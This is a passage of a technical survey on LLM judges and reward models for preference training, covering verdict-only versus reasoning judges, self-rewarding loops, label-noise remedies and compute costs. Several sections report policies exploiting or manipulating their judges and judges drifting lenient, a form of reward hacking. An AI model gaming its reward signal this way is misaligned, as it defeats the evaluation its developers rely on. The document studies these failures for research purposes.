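Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone can reward bad reasoning. A pairwise judge has only two possible answers, so it is often right for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a correct verdict with a flawed critique 26% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 34% of the time. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics, where a wrong method rarely gives the right answer.

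Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, show that the soundness of a judge's reasoning can matter for the policy. They compared two reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed when trained with RRM-32B. Gemini 3 Pro also checked both judges' rationales against reference rationales. On one benchmark, it found unsound rationales behind 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

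They then trained new judges in two ways. Some received a reward for every correct verdict, while the rest received it only if their rationale also matched a reference written by Gemini 3 Pro, which gave them access to a stronger model's reasons. The table shows the resulting policies' average scores on eight benchmarks, where the starting policy scored 53.9.

| Judge size | Untrained judge | Rewarded for verdicts | Rewarded for verdicts and reasons |
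|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

Reinforcement learning on verdicts barely made the judge more useful for training policies, which agrees with the March result. Supervising the judge's reasons added about two points. Across a handful of judges, verdict accuracy correlated only weakly with the policies' results (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). The share of verdicts with both the right choice and a sound rationale correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96), but correlations this high from so few judges need to be confirmed.

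The gains over the starting policy also came entirely from conversational tests, which a language model usually grades. On the five tests with checkable answers, which cover mathematics, science, code and instruction following, all of these policies averaged below the model they started from. Supervising the reasons reduced that loss by one to two points compared with rewarding verdicts alone.

Human reasons might guide a judge better than another model's reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a measure of how well the judge's reasons matched those of human annotators. The judge's reasons overlapped with the human ones by 37%, compared with 25% for a judge trained on verdicts alone, and they report a 7% improvement in the trained policy's creative writing.

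People's written critiques are scarce, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to stretch a small number of them further. Only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs had one. From these, a helper model learned to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, and it then wrote such lists for the other pairs as well. A second helper marked each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong in the judge's critique. If m points are covered, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique scores

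q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge received this score as a bonus only when its verdict was correct, so a persuasive critique earned nothing if the verdict was wrong. When every sampled verdict on a pair was wrong, the judge could revise one of its critiques using the marked list, but without seeing the right answer. Neither helper is needed after training.

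To test whether reasoning before the verdict trains a better policy, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B policies for 100 GRPO steps with different versions of a 12-billion-parameter judge. IFEval tests whether responses obey checkable instructions, such as a word limit. Scores are percentages.

| Judge's training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
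| No policy training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdicts only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| Method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

EnGRICH scored highest on all three tests, beating training on verdicts alone by 2.2 to 3.3 points. The IFEval result is the most persuasive because a program, rather than a language model, checks the answers. But the paper gives no error bars for these scores, and gaps this small could partly be due to chance.

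The other two methods also used human critiques, but their policies did not beat the one from verdict-only supervision by more than noise could explain. Human critiques therefore don't always help, and how training uses them seems to matter. Li and colleagues' version of the first method learned from only the 12,000 pairs with critiques, which may have held it back.

It is also unclear how much of EnGRICH's gain came from better reasons. Its judge was also more accurate, averaging 70.3% across seven benchmarks of fixed pairs, compared with 67.4% for the judge trained on verdicts alone. All of the judges wrote critiques, so the comparison doesn't test whether a judge that gave only verdicts would have done as well. The run was also short, at 100 steps, whereas in the March study the gold scores under reasoning judges rose sharply only after 700 steps or more.

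### What a gold evaluator cannot show

The gold evaluator is correct by definition, so an experiment that uses one can't detect its mistakes. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their study. The design measures how far a policy drifts from the gold evaluator's preferences, but those preferences may differ from what people want. The 79% agreement in the October study was measured on stories written by people. Nobody measured how often the gold evaluator agreed with readers about stories written by a policy late in training.

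For this reason, a fall in the gold score is stronger evidence than a rise. If a policy's own judge gives it top marks while a stronger model rates it worse and worse, something has probably gone wrong. If both scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found a weakness that the two models share. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once policies could actively manipulate the model that scores them, though they thought their own policies were too weak to do so. The March study shows that an 8B policy can now do this. Its evidence against verdict-only judges is therefore stronger than its evidence for reasoning judges.

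The synthetic setting is also easier than real training because the models tend to agree with each other. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models' errors may be correlated, so results from a synthetic setting might not transfer. A judge trained on human labels lacks this advantage, so its score could diverge from the truth sooner.

A gold evaluator also cannot detect a fault that appears only across many responses, because it compares just two stories written for the same prompt. A person reading twenty stories in a row would soon see that nearly all of them began the same way, even though the opening may work well in each story.

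## What happens when a model judges itself over many rounds

The judges in the gold-evaluator experiments stayed fixed while the policy trained. When a model judges itself over several rounds, the judge changes too, because each round of training alters the weights that will judge the next. Training can make the model a better judge, which improves the next round's labels, or a more lenient or erratic one, which makes them worse. Experiments have found both effects. A 70B model improved at writing and perhaps slightly at judging over two rounds. Some 7B and 8B models kept improving for three or four rounds, while others peaked after one or two and then got worse.

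### Two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and on 1,630 examples of judging. Open Assistant includes human rankings but no written judgments, so a fine-tuned version of the model wrote the reasons and scores. The researchers kept the judgments whose scores put the responses in the same order as the human rankings.

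Each round then followed the same steps:

1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a separate model that stayed fixed, writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response out of five, after a short written justification. It does this three times, and the scores are averaged.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
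5. DPO trains the model on the round's pairs.

The paper reports three iterations, but the first is the initial fine-tuning, so only two were rounds of DPO, which used 3,964 and 6,942 preference pairs respectively. In the table, win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, and judging accuracy is agreement with human rankings of held-out pairs.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Judging accuracy (%) | Average response length (characters) |
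|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.9 | 78.7 | 1,092 |
| After one round of DPO | 15.4 | 80.4 | 1,552 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 20.4 | 81.7 | 2,552 |

Most of the improvement in judging accuracy came from the initial examples, which raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%. The self-generated pairs contained no examples of judging, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the later gains came from the model getting better at following instructions in general. But those gains were only 1.7 and 1.3 points on about 190 prompts, so they could be due to chance.

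The win rate is also hard to interpret because responses more than doubled in length and this version of the score doesn't correct for that. In a blind comparison of responses to 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models, but length may have swayed them too. Gains were small in mathematics and reasoning, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 78.1% to 72.4%. No run used an external reward model, so the study can't show whether self-judging was better than the usual alternative.

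The method is only partly on-policy, because the model writes all of a round's responses before it trains on any of them. With the batch size of 16, one pass over 6,942 pairs takes about 434 updates, and only the first uses responses from the current policy. The labels also become outdated, since the updated model might score the same responses differently. Based on the results of Lanchantin and colleagues, rounds of several hundred steps probably lose some of the benefit of fresh responses.

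### Training the model to judge its own judgments

The loop above trains the model to write responses but doesn't train it any further to judge them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares two of its own judgments of a response and picks the more accurate judgment. The best and worst judgments of that response then form a DPO pair, which trains the model's judging as pairs of responses train its writing.

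The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on judging examples, and ran for four rounds of 5,000 prompts. The model wrote seven responses to each prompt and judged each response eleven times. Only the first two rounds included pairs of judgments.

To stop responses from growing longer, the researchers also changed how they chose pairs. They used the shortest response scoring near the top as the preferred one and the longest scoring near the bottom as the rejected one. If scores ran from 2 to 5 and the tolerance was 0.1, any response scoring at least 4.7 counted as near the top. The comparison run used a similar rule but never trained the model's judging.

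| Round | Win rate, judging not trained | Win rate, judging trained | Agreement with people, judging not trained | Agreement with people, judging trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |

All figures are percentages, and the win rates are length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval 2.0. Average length stayed close to 2,000 characters in both runs, so the rule seems to have worked.

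Both policies improved in every round, but neither one's judgments matched human judgments more often at the end than at the start. The benefit of training the judge is also less clear than the final win rates suggest. The two runs were less than a point apart after three rounds, and the four-point gap in win rate appeared in the last round, when neither run was training its judging. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, with overlapping error bars.

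The final judges agreed with GPT-4 on only 57% and 53% of the 170 response pairs for which GPT-4 had a consistent preference. They could still train a better policy, probably because the training pairs came from near the top and bottom of seven scored responses, where differences are easier to see. When the judges chose their own highest- and lowest-scoring responses, GPT-4 agreed with each judge about 64% of the time.

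### How the loop fails

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports a separate test in which successive judges scored a fixed set of responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. The responses were the same, so the judge had become more lenient. The meta-judge, which picks the better of two judgments, seems to have caused this. When the two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. It also developed a strong position bias, choosing the first of two judgments with equal scores 88% of the time, up from 48%.

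When a judge gives most responses similar scores, they yield fewer preference pairs for training. In another experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a model that had not trained on judging examples gave most responses a 4 and sometimes didn't follow the scoring format. It produced only 541 usable pairs in one round and 429 in the next, compared with thousands in the main experiment. A judge can still make some distinctions when its scores bunch together. The Meta-Rewarding judge began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was instructed to give whole points.

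A related problem is that responses may become more alike. The evidence for this in self-judging is indirect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that ties were frequent because responses differed little in quality, and that improvements became harder to detect as scores approached the maximum. The ArenaRL experiments showed the problem more directly, in agents trained with a separate judge.

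Longer responses can hide a lack of progress. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports results from three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The model's average response grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, and its plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell to 24.0%. The second and third rounds therefore seem to have made the responses longer without improving them.

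The loop could also reinforce a model's bias toward its own style. The clearest case is labelling with the implicit DPO reward, which involves no written judgment and favours the response whose likelihood has risen more since training began. These labels always favour the direction in which training has already moved the model, whether or not that direction was good.

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tracked a Llama-3 model of about 7 billion parameters that labelled its own responses in this way. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics for this model and for a version with the remedy described below.

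| Labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Implicit reward with CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |

The plain loop gained less than a point and then lost more than twelve. An experiment that stopped after two rounds would have missed most of the decline. In SELF-JUDGE, the gains shrank over repeated rounds, but no collapse was reported.

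These results don't isolate the effect of self-preference, since other labelling errors could also accumulate. For a judge that writes its scores, a direct test would compare, after every round, the scores it gives its own text with the scores it gives equally good text by other models.

### Using disagreement to find bad labels

CREAM has the current model and the previous round's model rank the same five responses to a prompt. It computes C, the average share of response pairs that both models put in the same order. If they agree on eight of the ten pairs, C is 0.8 for that prompt. The training loss is C times the ordinary DPO loss plus (1 − C) times the loss with the label reversed.

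The gradient of this loss equals the expected gradient when each label is correct with probability C, so at C = 0.8 the gradient falls to zero once the scaled margin in favor of the preferred response reaches 1.39. In effect, CREAM uses the rate at which the two models agree as the probability that a label is correct.

Two versions of one model can agree on a ranking and both be wrong. Agreement in later rounds was between 81% and 92%, yet Wang and colleagues report that the models' accuracy at ranking pairs was at most 70%. CREAM still scored 83.4% in the second round, compared with 81.3% for softening every label by a fixed amount and 80.7% for the plain loop.

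Zhou and colleagues compare the preference labels from a model's written judgments with those from its implicit reward. In a plain self-rewarding run with Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance. They disagreed almost as often on pairs from the round that had just finished. After training, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the labels used in that round, so the judge's new labels apparently contradicted many of its earlier ones. The judge was probably close to guessing, since it was right only about half the time on RewardBench pairs whose two responses it scored differently.

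Their remedy is to relabel each pair at every training step. The judge now compares the two responses directly, and they average its verdict probabilities over two templates and both response orders. An extra loss pulls the judge's preference and the implicit reward together when either is confident, and DPO trains only on pairs where the two agree. Within a round, this updates the labels but not the responses.

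Over three rounds, the new method raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-judging left it almost unchanged at 10.7%. The new method also raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%.

It is less clear that consistency caused the improvement. Removing either the extra loss or the agreement filter from the last round lowered the final score by only 2.2 to 2.5 points, and the policy still gained about four points in that round. Direct comparisons, fresh labels and a penalty on long responses may explain much of the improvement. Checking whether a judge and an implicit reward agree also can't reveal an error that both have learned.

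### Judging one step at a time

A model that gives each of its own math solutions a single score may miss one wrong step among many correct ones. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the model write six candidates for the next step and compare them in pairs. The best and worst become a DPO pair, and the solution continues from the best. If all six candidates tie, the search goes back one step.

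In a separate check, GPT-4o's comparisons between steps agreed with human evaluations 88% of the time, while its scores for whole solutions agreed only 32% of the time.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in per cent.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole-solution scores | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, step comparisons | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
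| 72B, whole-solution scores | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B, step comparisons | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

The averages make the 72B result look stronger than it is. About four fifths of the gain comes from eight more correct answers on two competition tests, which have only 30 and 40 questions but count as much in the average as the larger tests. On MATH, a much larger test, the 72B model gained one point. The 7B model's gain of almost four points there is better evidence of improvement.

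Judging accuracy stayed near 92% for the 7B model and 95% for the 72B model over the three rounds. OpenAI's o1 had written the initial judging examples for both models, and a separately trained model had helped select them. The experiment therefore shows that an already accurate judge can stay accurate through three rounds of training on mathematics, but it does not show that a model can become an accurate judge without outside help.

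### Self-judging and external reward models over equal rounds

Two of these studies also ran the same number of rounds with an external reward model choosing the pairs. The Mistral-7B scores are length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, and the Llama scores are average test accuracies (%) after two rounds.

| Study and model | Start | Plain self-labelling | External reward model | Self-labelling with the study's remedy |
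|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral-7B | About 10.5 | 10.7 with written scores, 14.2 with implicit rewards | 15.9 | 24.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-2 | 49.4 | 40.1 | 59.4 | 50.5 |

The external reward model beat plain self-labelling in every comparison, though by less than two points in two of them. With Llama-2, the weakest model, it led by 19 points. Part of that lead came from the correct answers to the training questions, which Wang and colleagues also gave the reward model.

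The improved self-labelling methods beat the reward model in two of the three cases, but they changed the training loss as well as the labels, while the reward-model runs used ordinary DPO. Softening or filtering doubtful labels might have helped those runs too, so these results don't show that a model's own labels were better than the reward model's.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also includes a comparison in which Starling-RM-34B chose the pairs for the first round. The resulting policy had a win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model judged itself. The researchers suspect that the reward model favoured long responses. One round can't show which labeller would have worked better over four.

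### Letting a stronger model correct the judge

Consistency checks use only what the model already knows. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) bring in an outside expert, but only for a small share of the judgments. In their main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes plans for AI alignment experiments, and another copy of Haiku grades them. Claude Opus 4.5 stands in for the human expert. Training uses reinforcement learning on scores for single plans, not DPO on pairs.

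Training Haiku directly on Opus's scores raised Opus's grades of its plans by 18 points out of 100 and took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. Ye and Benton treat this gain as the full performance gap. When an untrained copy of Haiku was the grader instead, the trained model recovered 39% of the gap before Opus's scores began to fall. Adding a scoring guide based on Opus's feedback to the grader's prompt did no better, recovering about 35% of the gap.

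Fine-tuning the grader on Opus's written critiques and scores closed the whole gap with very roughly 10,000 expert judgments, about a tenth as many as direct training. The smaller of two successful schedules used 3,000 judgments at the start and 1,500 more every 250 training steps. Each new batch covered plans from the latest policy, so the grader could learn about weaknesses that the policy had started to exploit.

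A second test had Qwen3-8B write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. The untrained grader recovered 8% of the gap. Fine-tuning the grader on critiques recovered about 80% with the same schedule of 3,000 and 1,500 judgments, and all of it with a much larger schedule. A grader that learned only Opus's numerical scores did much worse, even with as much data as the largest schedule. The policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. This fits the earlier finding that judges trained on a gold evaluator's reasoning hold up better than those trained on its verdicts alone.

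Ye and Benton also retrained the story-writing policy from scratch with graders saved after different rounds. A grader trained only on feedback about the original policy's stories couldn't recover the full gap, but graders from later rounds could. This is good evidence for continuing to collect expert judgments as the policy changes.

Opus, the expert, supplied both the feedback and the final grades, so recovering 100% of the gap means getting grades from Opus as high as direct training did. Human experts might grade differently, and their critiques might be harder to imitate. Each method also had only one or two training runs.

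## What judging costs and what developers have chosen

Ye and Benton needed about a tenth as many expert judgements when the expert taught a grader as when it scored every response itself. But a developer also pays to train the labeller, hold it in memory while the policy trains, and run it on every new batch of responses. A reward model usually costs less to run than a judge of the same size. The difference depends mostly on whether the judge reasons and how many responses it compares.

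### Preference labels

Unlike prompted judges, reward models and trained judges need preference labels. This includes self-judges like SELF-JUDGE that learn to judge from an existing dataset.

Reasoning can make up for a shortage of labels. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge from Qwen3-8B on 20,000 pairs. The judge can give a verdict immediately or reason first. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench was 77.6% without reasoning and 84.2% with it. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model built on the same base model, averaged 83.2% after training on about 20 million annotations.

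So a developer can make a judge more accurate by collecting labels once, or by using a little more compute each time to let the judge reason. The comparison is rough because the training methods also differed, and the 20,000 pairs came from datasets that other people had already labelled.

### Training the labeller and running it

Song and colleagues timed three labellers built on Qwen3-32B with the same data and hardware: an ordinary reward model; RM-R1, a reasoning judge that compares responses in pairs; and their own IRPM, a reasoning judge that scores one response at a time. They used eight GPUs to train each labeller and sixteen to train a policy with it, eight of which ran the labeller. The table converts their times into GPU-hours.

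| Labeller | Training the labeller | Training one policy | Total | Labelling time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 168 | 608 | 776 | 133 |
| IRPM | 656 | 752 | 1,408 | 210 |
| RM-R1 | 480 | 1,728 | 2,208 | 560 |

Developers train the labeller once but often train many policies while they look for good settings. After ten policies, the pairwise judge would have cost 2.8 times as much as the reward model, and IRPM 1.3 times as much.

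The figures in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* also show that running a reasoning judge can take more compute than training it. One epoch of fine-tuning took about 10 hours on 8 GPUs. Verdict-only judges needed one or two epochs, or 80 to 160 GPU-hours. Reasoning judges needed two or three epochs, followed by 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs, for a total of roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours.

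A full policy run then took about 120 hours. It used 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the reasoning judge, so the judge occupied 3,840 GPU-hours. An 8B judge fits in the memory of one of these GPUs, and the other 31 were there for speed. Some of the judge's GPUs may have been idle while the policy was generating text, so the 3,840 GPU-hours are the time reserved on the hardware and an upper limit on the computation the judge used.

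For comparison, each SELF-JUDGE experiment used at most 720 GPU-hours (8 GPUs for 90 hours). Those runs were smaller in several ways, but using a judge that generates only one token per comparison surely also reduced the compute needed.

### Memory

Lee and colleagues measure memory use by how many copies of the base model a method needs. They count two for offline DPO, the policy and the reference model. They count two for SELF-JUDGE as well, because its reference model also serves as the judge, and three for RLHF. The RLHF count leaves out PPO's value network, which would bring it to four.

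A model in training needs much more memory than a frozen one, which a count of copies doesn't show. With the usual AdamW optimiser and mixed-precision arithmetic, a model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen model needs about 2. The last column applies these figures to 7-billion-parameter models and excludes the memory used by the text itself.

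| Method | Models in memory | Copies | Approximate memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Policy, reference | 2 | 126 |
| Online DPO with a frozen self-judge | Policy, reference that also judges | 2 | 126 |
| Online DPO with a separate judge or reward model | Policy, reference, labeller | 3 | 140 |
| RLHF with GRPO | Policy, reference, reward model | 3 | 140 |
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, reference, reward model, value network | 4 | 252 |

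A frozen self-judge therefore saves only about a tenth of the memory that a separate labeller of the same size would need. Dropping the value network saves far more, and a developer can do that with any labeller.

The self-judge's advantage grows under LoRA, which Lee and colleagues used. Turning off the weights LoRA adds restores the original model, so the policy and its frozen judge can share one 14 GB copy of that model. A separate 7B labeller would roughly double the memory needed for weights.

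A separate judge can also be much larger than the policy. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a model with about 30 billion parameters, using a judge with 235 billion.

### Computation per label

With only two responses per prompt, a judge that outputs only a verdict needs little more computation than a reward model. If the prompt is 100 tokens long, each response 400 and the judging template 200, a reward model processes the prompt with each response, for a total of 1,000 tokens. The judge processes 1,100 tokens to compare the responses once, or 2,200 to compare them in both orders. Neither labeller needs to generate more than one token. The policy generates 800 tokens to produce both responses, and generating tokens is much slower than processing input because the model generates them one at a time.

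If the judge reasons, labelling can take longer than writing the responses. The best 8B reasoning judge in Liu and colleagues' study wrote about 980 tokens per judgement. It scored responses one at a time, and a pairwise judge might write more or less (the J1 judges wrote about half as much). At 980 tokens per judgement, judging a pair in both orders takes 1,960 tokens, nearly two and a half times as many as the policy wrote.

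Wu and colleagues found that their 8B judge took 0.12 seconds to give an immediate verdict and 27 seconds to give one after reasoning, about 230 times as long. The gap in GPU time per judgement should be smaller in a training run, where a GPU works on many judgements at once.

Judging compute grows much faster with the number of responses for some methods than for others. The table assumes 16 responses to one prompt and 980 tokens of reasoning per judge call. The judge sees each pair in both orders where the method requires it. The policy writes 6,400 tokens for the same prompt. In the circle method, the judge compares each response with the next, and the last with the first.

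| Method | Calls in one order | Calls in both orders | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 16 | Not needed | 0 |
| Reasoning judge, scoring single responses | 16 | Not needed | 15,680 |
| Circle | 16 | Not needed | 15,680 |
| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 29,400 |
| Round robin | 120 | 240 | 235,200 |

When a round robin compares every pair of responses in both orders, the judge writes 37 times as many tokens as the policy. For this reason, Lee and colleagues chose a knockout tournament instead when their model picked among 16 of its own responses.

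Liu and colleagues measured a similar effect in training. On the same hardware, training a policy took about six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a judge that scored single responses. At the pairwise judge's speed, a full run of 1,200 steps would last about a month. They sampled eight responses per prompt, which form 28 pairs. Judging each pair once takes 3.5 times as many calls as scoring each response, and judging each pair in both orders takes seven times as many.

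Slow judging can also make the data less fresh. Lee and colleagues suggest that *Self-Rewarding Language Models* trained in large rounds because having the model reason about every response took so much compute.

### Scoring single responses with a judge

A pairwise judge compares responses two at a time, so the number of calls grows quickly with the number of responses. Bradley–Terry training avoids this by using preference pairs to train a reward model that scores each response on its own, and IRPM does something similar for a judge that writes critiques.

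For each labelled pair, the judge evaluates the preferred and rejected responses separately. It writes four critiques of each, and every critique ends with a score from 0 to 10. A score for the preferred response receives a reward of 1 if it is above the rejected response's average score, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected response receives a reward of 1 if it is below the preferred response's average. GRPO then reinforces the critiques whose scores received a reward of 1.

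In the railway bridge example, the response that admits ignorance might get scores of 8, 7, 7 and 5, averaging 6.75, and the one that invents an engineer might get 7, 6, 5 and 4, averaging 5.5. The 5 for the honest response and the 7 for the invented one earn −1, and the other six scores earn 1. If annotators called the honest response much better, its scores would have to be more than a point above 5.5 to earn 1.

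Song and colleagues also tried a reward that grew with the gap between the scores. Training collapsed because the judge could keep increasing its reward by widening the gap, even after it had the order right.

The loss of accuracy from judging responses separately was small. Three 32B labellers trained on the same 21,000 pairs had these average accuracies on RM-Bench and JudgeBench:

- Reward model: 71.6%
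- IRPM: 77.1%
- Pairwise judge: 77.7%

The pairwise judge did better on RM-Bench, and IRPM did better on JudgeBench. IRPM gave both responses the same score in about 8% of pairs across the benchmarks. Averaging eight scores per response reduced this to 0.5% but takes eight times as many calls.

The policy results also favour IRPM, though they come from a narrow test. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several labellers and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Training with IRPM raised accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than training with the Skywork reward model or RRM, a pairwise reasoning judge. IRPM made eight judgements per prompt, while RRM made 32 comparisons. When IRPM made four judgements per response, matching RRM's 32 per prompt, accuracy rose to 56.6%, which was also higher than with RM-R1.

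MMLU-Pro questions have correct answers, so these results are weak evidence about helpfulness or tact. The Skywork model also had a different base model and training data from the reward model in the timing test, so the fastest labeller in the timing table has no policy result to compare with IRPM's.

### Reasoning only about uncertain pairs

The judge that Wu and colleagues built reasons only when it is unsure of its immediate verdict. One model does both jobs. It first learns to put the right letter, A or B, in its first token. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to reason whenever the word "tie" follows the judging prompt. The developer adds that word only if two measures of confidence are both low:

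- The first is the difference between the probabilities of A and B.
- The second falls as more probability goes to tokens other than A and B, which suggests that the model is not ready to choose.

Each threshold is the average value on training pairs where the immediate verdict was right.

With this rule, the 8B judge averaged 84.3%, compared with 84.2% when it always reasoned, and it wrote 22.5% fewer tokens and took 27% less time. In an earlier design, an 8B reward model sends uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1. That design did about as well on RewardBench but scored six points lower on RM-Bench, and it needs a second, much larger model.

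Across 14,632 test pairs, reasoning would have corrected 1,523 wrong immediate verdicts, and the rule sent all but 64 of those pairs on for reasoning. On another 860 pairs, the immediate verdict was right and the reasoned one was wrong.

The savings would probably be smaller on a policy's own responses, because two responses from the same policy are often close in quality and the judge would have low confidence more often. The savings were 39% on RewardBench, where many pairs are easy, and 6% on JudgeBench, where most are hard. A policy might also learn to write responses that make the judge confident and wrong, and those would never reach the reasoning stage. The main experiments use fixed pairs, so they can't show whether this happens. Replacing a round robin with 16 single scores would save far more, about 93% of the reasoning tokens in the example above.

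### Preference pairs at Ai2

Developers' technical reports show which of these costs they accepted. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes unusually complete training recipes. For Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, it followed a process modelled on UltraFeedback, in which a prompted judge rates responses from a varied pool of models. According to Liu and colleagues, some pairs in the Tülu 3 data came from the fine-tuned Llama model that was about to be trained, and others came from the pool. Even the model's own responses were on-policy only at the start of DPO.

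For the reasoning version of its next model, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 built the DPO pairs without a judge. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response to each of 200,000 prompts, and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Ai2 assumed that the larger model's response was better. None of the pairs were on-policy. Ai2 said it did not use the older process because that process needs a varied pool of models, and few open models at the time showed their reasoning.

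Ai2 also reports that further fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's responses made the Olmo model worse, but using the same kind of responses as the preferred half of a pair made it better. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, imitating a strong model had usually worked as well as AI feedback or better. The results may differ because the Olmo model had already learned most of what it could from imitation.

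The gains from DPO were uneven. For the 7B model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 43.9% to 50.6%, and accuracy on a programming test rose from 67.8% to 75.1%. The score for following checkable instructions and accuracy on MATH each fell by two points.

Ai2 still used judges for Olmo 3. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, it combined pairs made from a strong and a weak model with pairs labelled by a judge, and found that each kind improved the results. It also trained the reasoning model with reinforcement learning after DPO, using a judge for some of the rewards. This worked better than starting reinforcement learning straight after fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in some models, where other models' responses helped first and the policy's own responses helped later.

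### Trained judges at NVIDIA

NVIDIA chose a trained reasoning judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano*. Its base was Qwen3-235B, and its training data combined human preferences from HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena with synthetic examples about safety. For each pair, the judge reasons, scores both responses from 1 to 5, and then gives a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its reward during training was

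R = −10f − |error in first score| − |error in second score| − |error in ranking|,

where f is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the correct answers are 4, 2 and a ranking of 2, a judge that answers 4, 3 and 2 gets −1. A judge that picks the right response but misjudges how good both are still loses reward.

The policy then trained by reinforcement learning on its own new responses, 16 for each of 128 prompts per step. NVIDIA rejected a round robin, in which every pair of responses to a prompt is compared, because 15,360 comparisons per step would have taken too much compute. Instead, it arranged each prompt's responses in a circle and compared each one with the next, which took 2,048 comparisons per step. Each response appeared once in the first position and once in the second, which also helped with position bias.

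NVIDIA averages the two scores that each response receives and uses the ranking only to break ties. Counting wins would be crude, because each response in the circle has only two opponents. The method combines comparing and scoring, because the judge sees two responses together but rates each one.

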